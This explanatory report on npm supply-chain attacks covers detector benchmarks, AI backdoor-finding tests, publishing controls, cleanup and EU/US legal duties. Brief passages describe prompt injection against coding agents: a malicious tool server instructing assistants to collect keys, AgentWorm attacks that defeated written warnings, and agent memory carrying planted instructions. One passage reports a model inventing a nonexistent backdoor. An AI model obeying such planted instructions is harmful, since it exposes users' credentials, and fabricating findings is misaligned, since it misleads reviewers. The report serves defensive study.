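| GENIE | Strict patterns, such as three kinds of system information going to one web address | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| SAP, decision tree version | Statistical resemblance to 102 known malicious packages | 65.6% | 99.9% |
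| SocketAI | A language model's judgment of the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison of the code with reports on known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Packj caught almost all the malware, but it also flagged 86% of the harmless packages. Nearly everything GENIE flagged was malicious, but it missed more than half the malware.

SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard found more than twice as much malware. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own findings, and the model often rejected correct ones as a result. IntelGuard gives the model similar cases from a collection of more than 8,000 reports. The comparison may overstate IntelGuard's advantage, since all the malware in the test was already public and some of the reports in the collection may have described it. Guo and colleagues also had to rebuild SocketAI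 from a published description, so the commercial product may perform better than their version.

Detectors that examine only program code could not have caught 1,362 of the malicious packages (21%), because these contained no malicious JavaScript. The whole attack was a command in the package's settings file that ran during installation. Many legitimate packages have similar commands. npm's new default of blocking unapproved install scripts should stop many such attacks without relying on detection.

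The detectors analyze JavaScript as it would run on a server or a developer's machine, so they are worse at recognizing code meant to tamper with web pages in a browser. IntelGuard found 98.5% of the packages that sent out stolen data but only 62.5% of those that altered web pages.

About 80% of the malware made no attempt to avoid detection. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm's lack of mandatory scanning before publication, which lets simple attacks work. The test therefore mostly measures performance against attackers who were not trying to hide. On average, the detectors caught only 53% of packages that used tricks to resist analysis. But packages with four or more evasion techniques triggered more detectors than packages with two or three, because heavy disguise is itself suspicious.

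Scanning packages after publication can be quick but still too late to stop an attack from spreading. During the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack, a scanner run by the security company Panther analyzed the first infected package about 19 minutes after its release, but new infected releases kept appearing for nearly 14 hours.

### Why trained detectors got worse

Some detectors learn from examples of malware instead of following rules that people write. Guo and colleagues tested each detector, unchanged, on malware from different years. The decision tree version of SAP found 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Cerebro, another trained detector, found 77% of those from 2022 but only 27% of those from 2024 and 2025.

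The malware had become simpler rather than more carefully hidden. The average malicious package made 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, and fewer packages contained scrambled text. SAP had learned to treat scrambled text as a warning sign, so it classified plain code that ran a single command as harmless.

GuardDog's recall recovered to 91% for the latest malware because its rules covered the install scripts that attackers had begun to use more. IntelGuard detected more than 91% of malware in every period from 2021 on. Guo and colleagues conclude that detectors stay effective longer when they look for actions malware has to take, such as collecting data and sending it out, than when they look for coding style. But packages contain less and less evidence of these actions, since a package can now download and run its real payload with one short command.

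### Why most alarms are false

Almost half the packages in this test were malicious, whereas nearly all the packages on a registry are harmless. That difference has a huge effect on precision. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious releases and 1% of harmless ones. In a million releases:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

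There are about 105 false alarms for every real one. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability that a release is malicious from 0.01% to 0.94%. If an expert spent 2.2 minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 370 hours, or almost four hours per malicious release found. A large registry could manage that, but a volunteer who scans her own dependencies would probably stop reading the alarms.

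The same calculation applies to real detectors. IntelGuard flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or 1.5%. If one release in 10,000 were malicious, its precision would fall from 98.2% to about 0.6%, with nearly 160 false alarms for each malicious package it caught. SAP's decision tree would do better, with about ten false alarms for each catch, but that estimate rests on only five false alarms, and it missed most of the malware from 2023. Both detectors may actually raise fewer false alarms per catch, because popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones.

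In the example, real alarms would equal false ones only if the detector flagged about one harmless release in 10,500. Requiring two detectors to agree can help approach that rate. If each flagged 1% of harmless releases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 0.01% of them.

In practice, the two tools' mistakes are related. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 179 packages in the test and IntelGuard 108, so they would both have flagged about three of the same harmless packages if their mistakes were unrelated. The published precision for the pair implies that both flagged 29, presumably because some harmless packages would trigger almost any detector. Requiring both tools to flag a package would still cut the number of false alarms per real one from nearly 160 to about 46, but lower recall to 86%.

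Guo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement to save money. GuardDog, which takes about 2.6 seconds per package, screens everything, and a language model examines only the packages GuardDog flags. Counting a package as malicious if either detector flags it increases recall instead, but a poor second detector can add far more false alarms than correct detections. Adding Packj to GuardDog this way found 665 more malicious packages and caused 6,015 more false alarms.

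### Backdoors in compiled programs

npm packages at least contain code that people can read. Much commercial software comes only as a compiled program, without the names and structure that make source code understandable. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, describe BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors in such programs. The researchers added backdoors to four open-source network programs, compiled them and gave the agents standard analysis tools. In most tasks, an agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor. The backdoors were not well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

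In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Across all models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm. In one of these false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor in the handling of a command-line option, but the code it described did not exist.

In another case, the researchers altered dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses, so that it would run any command hidden in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and recognized that it ran commands, but dismissed this as a normal feature because dnsmasq does run scripts for legitimate reasons. It never checked where the commands came from.

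The published scores have barely changed since. In late November, the top score on the leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, was still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched that score with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The newest model listed was GPT-5.4, so the leaderboard doesn't cover the much stronger models released later in the year. Scores also depend on a model's effort setting. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 9% at its ordinary setting and 46% at a very high one, where it also raised no false alarms.

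That last result is promising, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would have to check about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* lists an average cost of $4.29 and a time of 45 minutes per run for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the test would cost about $1.3 million.

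### The flaws that AI found in 2026

AI has been far more successful at finding accidental flaws, though in early 2026 AI-generated reports overwhelmed some software projects. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because they were receiving too much AI-generated junk. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) recounts. Part of the problem was that different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. GitHub began requiring a working demonstration with every report about its own products.

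By then many of the reports were genuine. Infosecurity's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* dates the change to the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to stronger models. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70.

Microsoft built MDASH, a system for finding software flaws, with several members of the team that won a US government competition for finding and fixing flaws automatically (Microsoft, 2026). In May it found 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. In a test on flaws that Microsoft already knew about, it found 96% of those in one Windows component and all of those in another (InfoQ, 2026). The test shows that MDASH can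 recognize known kinds of flaws, but the 16 new flaws are better evidence that it can find ones nobody has reported.

MDASH uses separate agents to look for flaws, debate them, remove duplicates and check whether an attacker could exploit them. Filtering is a large part of the work. In a later pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Some tools also repair the flaws. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

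### From accidental flaws to deliberate ones

Some of this ability should carry over to backdoors. If a login program skips a permission check, an attacker can exploit the gap whether or not it was deliberate, and a tool can find it without determining intent. The dnsmasq backdoor was this kind of flaw. A tool looking for ordinary flaws would check whether an outsider could control the command, and that check would have exposed the backdoor even if the model had misjudged its purpose.

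Unlike vulnerable code, code that steals publishing tokens has no flaw to exploit and works as its author intended. Running it shows what it does, but someone still has to decide whether it should be doing that. This is easy to decide for a date formatter, which has no reason to read passwords or contact a server, but much harder for a backup program, whose job is to copy private files to another computer. Grabowski and colleagues give the example of manufacturers that put hidden administrator passwords in network routers so that they can help customers remotely. Anyone else who learns such a password can use it as a backdoor.

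Requiring a working demonstration filters out many false reports of accidental flaws, but it is less useful for reports of malicious code. It can also lead reviewers to reject a report of a real backdoor. If the trigger requires a secret key, as in XZ Utils, an outsider cannot activate the backdoor in an unaltered copy of the program.

Attackers can also adapt to the tools, whereas a programmer who makes a mistake is not trying to hide it. Wang, Cheng and Xie found in *PRWeaver* (2026) that AI reviewers miss more attacks when the attacker mixes malicious code with genuine, harmless changes, but that splitting the malicious code over several changes does not by itself hide it. An attacker may have access to the same models as the defenders and can test in advance whether they flag a change. A tool's high score on accidental flaws therefore probably overstates how well it would detect deliberate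 sabotage.

The gap between MDASH's 96% and BinaryAudit's 49% does not measure the difference between finding accidental flaws and finding planted backdoors, because the two tests used different models and programs, and BinaryAudit withheld the source code. A fair comparison would give one current model a set of similar programs, some with accidental flaws, some with planted backdoors, and enough clean ones to measure false alarms.

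## Limiting spread, removing infections and legal duties

Some malicious code will get past reviewers and scanners. Defenders can still delay it, keep it away from valuable credentials and reduce the number of people who install it before someone notices. They can do this without knowing in advance which package is malicious.

### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 blocks unapproved install scripts by default, which would have stopped a package infected by ChainDrop from doing anything during installation. The worm still spread through npm in August 2026, four weeks after npm 12's release. The default does not protect machines running older versions, and Elastic Security Labs advised developers to upgrade. Once running, ChainDrop could still publish with stolen tokens that bypassed two-factor authentication. It could also start from a project's editor settings, which npm does not control.

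The Tensorlake release in October also used an install script, so its author presumably still expected some machines to run it. The testmetest worm, discovered the same month, left infected files in developers' source repositories, and a change to npm's installer cannot remove those files.

Attackers can also do without install scripts, because a package's other code still runs when a program loads it (NodeSource, *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?*). In July attackers published five infected versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, which makes tools for software that communicates by messages. According to Microsoft (2026), the malicious code ran when a program loaded the packages, so blocking install scripts did not stop it. StepSecurity (2026) found the same method in two Joyfill packages later that month.

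Blocking install scripts therefore mainly delays malicious code from installation until the package is first used, and a warning may arrive in that time. The delay could be days on a developer's laptop, but a build pipeline may install a package and run it in the same minute.

The protection also depends on who can approve exceptions. npm keeps the list of approved scripts in a project file, so a coding agent that can edit the project and run commands could approve a script itself. Some other systems avoid this problem by design. According to a comparison on blog.stephane-robert.info (2026), Go runs no package code during installation, and PHP's Composer has never run dependencies' scripts.

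### Waiting before installing a new release

Many malicious releases disappear within hours, so waiting a day before installing any new release will usually avoid them. The 2026 times below come from Likhith's ChainDrop timeline, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) and iTnews' *Checkmarx-style supply chain attack hits password manager Bitwarden* (2026).

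| Malicious release | Time until someone removed, replaced or reported it |
|---|---|
| cacheable-request 13.0.20 (ChainDrop, August 2026) | About 28 minutes |
| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 (GHAPPIER, September 2026) | About 36 minutes |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool (April 2026) | 93 minutes |
| keyv 6.0.0 (ChainDrop, August 2026) | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Slowest ChainDrop packages | More than 7 hours |
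| XZ Utils (2024) | 33 days |

A 24-hour wait would probably have been enough in every case except XZ Utils. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting because it can't include undiscovered attacks.

pnpm, an alternative to the npm installer, has imposed a 24-hour wait since April 2026. npm has offered a waiting period since February but leaves it off by default. If people found malware only by falling victim to it, a universal wait would just postpone the discovery. Scanners reduce this problem because they examine new releases immediately, and StepSecurity's flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes. XZ Utils was different, since Freund discovered that backdoor by running it.

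Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. GitHub's update tool sensibly exempts security fixes from its three-day wait, but a malicious release mistaken for a security fix would also skip the wait.

Many projects rely on a lockfile to keep out unexpected versions. Backstage, an open-source portal for software developers, had one, but its tests created a new application on each run and downloaded the latest versions of that application's dependencies. Likhith found ten Backstage test runs in which ChainDrop had contacted its control server. A waiting period would have protected these tests only if it applied to every installation, including temporary ones.

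### Controlling who can publish

In May 2026, npm introduced *staged publishing*, which keeps an uploaded release private until the package's author approves it with a second login step. If a worm steals the publishing token of the date formatter's author, it can upload an infected release, but it can't make the release public with the token alone.

Staged publishing is optional, and it helps only if the person approving a release notices that something is wrong. The keyv attacker tried to make the malicious install script look intentional by adding a test that checked for it, then deleted the test 21 minutes later. Someone who maintains dozens of packages might approve such a release out of habit. Staged publishing would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had the authority to approve XZ Utils releases.

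Short-lived credentials are another way to stop a worm from spreading through stolen tokens. With *trusted publishing*, npm gives build pipelines temporary tokens, so the author's laptop holds no permanent token for malware to steal. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can still publish, as the keyv attacker did.

GHAPPIER, a program that downloads further malware, got into a package the same way in September. The attacker, who could already change the project's main branch, edited three lines so that every update to that branch started the release process. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the process to publish without human involvement. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm. It recommends an alert whenever someone changes what can start a release.

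Likhith argues that requiring another person to review changes to the main branch would have stopped the keyv attack, but many small projects have no second reviewer. Reviewing the main branch was also not enough to protect Red Hat. In June an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to put a fake release process on temporary branches, and npm accepted more than 30 infected packages, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). Projects therefore also need to restrict which branches can publish.

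### What attestations and component lists show

A provenance attestation shows a package's origin, not that its source code was harmless or that the right person started the build.

In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack on TanStack in May 2026, an outsider proposed a change, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran the outsider's code with the project's permissions. That code altered files in a shared cache, which the release process later loaded. The attacker's code then took a temporary credential from the release process's memory and published 84 infected releases of 42 packages. The infected releases had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process.

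These built-in npm attestations reach only Level 2 of SLSA, a framework that grades the security of software builds, not Level 3 as several reports said (SLSA, 2026). Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing credentials. This isolation would have blocked the route through TanStack's cache but not the keyv attack, in which an isolated build would still have compiled the attacker's source code.

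GitHub has since restricted how less trusted processes can change shared caches. SLSA also suggests an alert for any release from a failed run. Both TanStack runs that published infected packages ended in failure, so such an alert could have exposed the attack within minutes.

Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) reports that in November attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to release malicious versions of bee-js, a JavaScript library for the Swarm storage network, and of the program Swarm Desktop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) adds that the attackers abused the release processes of Ethersphere, the project behind both. An accurate attestation for such a release would name Ethersphere, even though the software steals cryptocurrency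 keys.

Attestations do help against attackers who cannot use the official pipeline. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen token to publish infected versions of axios, a popular package for making web requests. The clearest warning sign was that these versions had no attestation. An impostor package with a similar name also cannot get an attestation from the real project's repository.

A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a program and their versions. A company with an up-to-date list for each program can quickly find out which programs contain keyv 6.0.0, but the list does not prevent an infection. It may leave out packages used only for building or testing, like the ones Backstage's tests downloaded. It also doesn't show whether a component's code is safe.

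### Isolation and least privilege

The Backstage runs did little known damage because they had no access to the project's stored secrets, only a temporary GitHub token that expired when each job finished. Likhith found no evidence of stolen credentials, even though the malware had run and contacted its server. Giving a program only the access it needs, known as *least privilege*, limits the damage malware can do, even if no one recognizes it.

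To be useful, network restrictions have to limit what a job can do on an approved site as well as which sites it can reach. The ChainDrop worm first downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, from GitHub. A list of approved addresses would have stopped that download only if it excluded GitHub's download pages, which many pipelines need. Blocking the worm's own server would still have left it able to publish stolen data in GitHub repositories.

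Isolation must also cover installation, which Tensorlake's did not. For an agent, least privilege could mean letting it edit one project but not read the user's passwords or publish packages. SANDWORM_MODE's malicious tool server sent coding assistants instructions to collect keys, which an assistant without access to the key files could not have followed. Restricting the agent alone would not have protected the keys, however, because the worm's ordinary code could still have read them with the user's permissions. The restrictions must also be enforced outside the agent, since written warnings failed to stop many of the AgentWorm attacks.

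### Why deleting the package is not enough

Deleting an infected package removes only one copy of the malware. The infected Bitwarden release also added code to the user's command-line startup files, so the malware could run again whenever the user opened a terminal. SANDWORM_MODE installed a script in Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code. Help Net Security reports that this script could download or run the worm again as the developer worked. After ChainDrop, Unit 42 found that infected copies can also remain in private mirrors of the registry and in the saved disk images that build machines start from.

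The order of cleanup matters. If the owner replaces passwords on a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal the new ones. If she revokes a stolen GitHub token first, a token monitor like the one in Mini Shai-Hulud may delete her files. The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) reports a similar function in the AsyncAPI malware. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a tool that lets companies revoke all of a user's credentials at once. This is useful in most break-ins but could set off such a monitor.

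For Tensorlake, Mishcon de Reya recommends isolating the infected machine and removing the malware's startup entries, then replacing credentials from a clean machine. The owner should rebuild the infected machine from trusted copies before giving it any of the new credentials. The drawback is that the thief can keep using the old credentials until the owner revokes them.

Shutting the machine down avoids much of this conflict. The monitor cannot delete files when it is not running, so she can immediately revoke the token from another computer and later recover her files without starting the infected system. However, shutting down destroys evidence held only in memory, and it works only if she knows which machines are infected.

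Replacing credentials can affect people who never installed the infected package. One of OpenAI's build processes downloaded the infected version of axios while preparing Mac apps for signing. OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, and Adventures in Nodeland reported that older versions of the apps would stop working after 8 May.

### Rebuilding agents that have memory

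An infection can persist in an agent's model, memory and add-ons, and Matsuoka points out that replacing only one of them can leave the infection in place. Memory is the hardest to restore, because a backup may also contain the malicious instruction, and an older backup loses more of what the agent has legitimately learned. If the system records where each memory came from, the owner can delete everything that came from the infected source, including rules and tools the agent later derived from it. Without such records, the owner may have to discard the whole memory.

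Agents that share files or messages can also reinfect one another. If the owner rebuilds them one at a time while they remain connected, an infected agent can pass the malicious instruction back to a clean one. The owner can prevent this by disconnecting all the agents, then cleaning them and their shared storage before reconnecting them. The storage needs cleaning too because leftover files can let agents back in, as they did in OpenAI's package store.

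### Conficker and PlugX

This advice assumes that the owner knows about the infection and acts on it. Many owners of computers infected with Conficker, a Windows worm, did not. The worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers. Later versions also spread through USB drives and by guessing passwords. The worm blocked access to security companies' websites, so victims had trouble getting help.

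Machines infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, and a later version generated 50,000 a day. An alliance of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses in advance to keep the attackers from using them. But Conficker accepted new code only if it carried the attackers' digital signature, so the alliance could count infected machines that contacted its servers but could not send them a cleanup program. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

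One version of PlugX, a spying tool that the US Justice Department attributed to hackers backed by China, spread through USB drives. It could be removed remotely because it obeyed a self-delete command from whoever controlled its server address. The French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned address in 2023 for $7. French police and Sekoia then led an international cleanup. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine court warrants and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. The Justice Department announced the operation in January 2025, and the FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

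Supporters of such operations can point to Conficker. A huge number of machines remained infected after warnings and voluntary cleanup, and each could infect others. The main objection is that the government runs commands on people's computers without their consent and usually tells them afterward. A mistake could also damage a computer that runs hospital or factory equipment. The Welchia worm of 2003 shows the danger of unsupervised cleanup. It removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

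PlugX was well suited to remote deletion because the FBI could use a narrow, tested command already built into the malware. However, deleting PlugX from a computer did not clean infected USB drives, which could bring it back. ChainDrop would be much harder to remove because doing so could require changing people's source code and replacing their credentials, and a mistake might break their projects.

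### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies responsible for the security of software and connected devices they sell there. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report two kinds of event to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The deadlines for the first two reports run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

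| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

An incident counts as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems, so a compromised build pipeline can qualify before anyone proves that a customer was harmed. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Even a prompt early warning may come too late to stop a worm like ChainDrop, which infected most of its packages in under four hours, but the warning could help other companies find infected copies.

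In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. Companies would still have to give the Act's 24-hour early warning.

Under the Act, a manufacturer's duties fall on a company that sells an app containing the date formatter, not on the author who shares it for free outside any commercial activity. From December 2027, the company must take care in choosing such components and keep a software bill of materials. The Act requires this list to cover at least the top-level dependencies, but a list that went no further would omit many of the packages through which ChainDrop could reach a product.

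Foundations and companies that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use can count as *open-source software stewards*. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, including a security policy and some reporting, and cannot be fined under the Act. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security or reporting rules. A registry does not become the manufacturer of a package just by hosting it.

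### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law covering software in general. Its rules depend on the industry, the customer and the type of incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write rules that would make operators of critical infrastructure report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a serious incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

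After the SolarWinds attack, the government also began requiring its software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement and let each agency decide what evidence to ask for.

Suing a software maker is often difficult because licenses usually limit liability and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023 for allegedly misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

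### Who answers for code an agent wrote

The Cyber Resilience Act places its duties on whoever sells a product under their own name, whether an employee, a contractor or a coding agent wrote the code. A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by showing that no person had read the faulty code. A coding agent is not a legal person and has no duties of its own.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim compensation for injury, damage to property or loss of private data caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that puts it in a commercial product can be liable for the defect. The directive does not compensate a business for stolen publishing tokens, so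 such a claim would depend on contracts and national law.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case was about a refund and does not settle who is liable for faulty code, but a company would probably have trouble making the same argument about its coding agent.

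Whether a company can recover its losses from the agent's developer is less certain and may depend on their contract, whether the agent was defective, and whether the company gave it unnecessary access or ignored warnings. Criminal law is a poorer fit when an agent breaks into a system on its own, because someone who gave it a legitimate task may not have had the intent that the court required in *United States v. Morris*. A victim may have a better chance with a negligence claim, which would depend on whether that person took reasonable care in isolating and supervising the agent.
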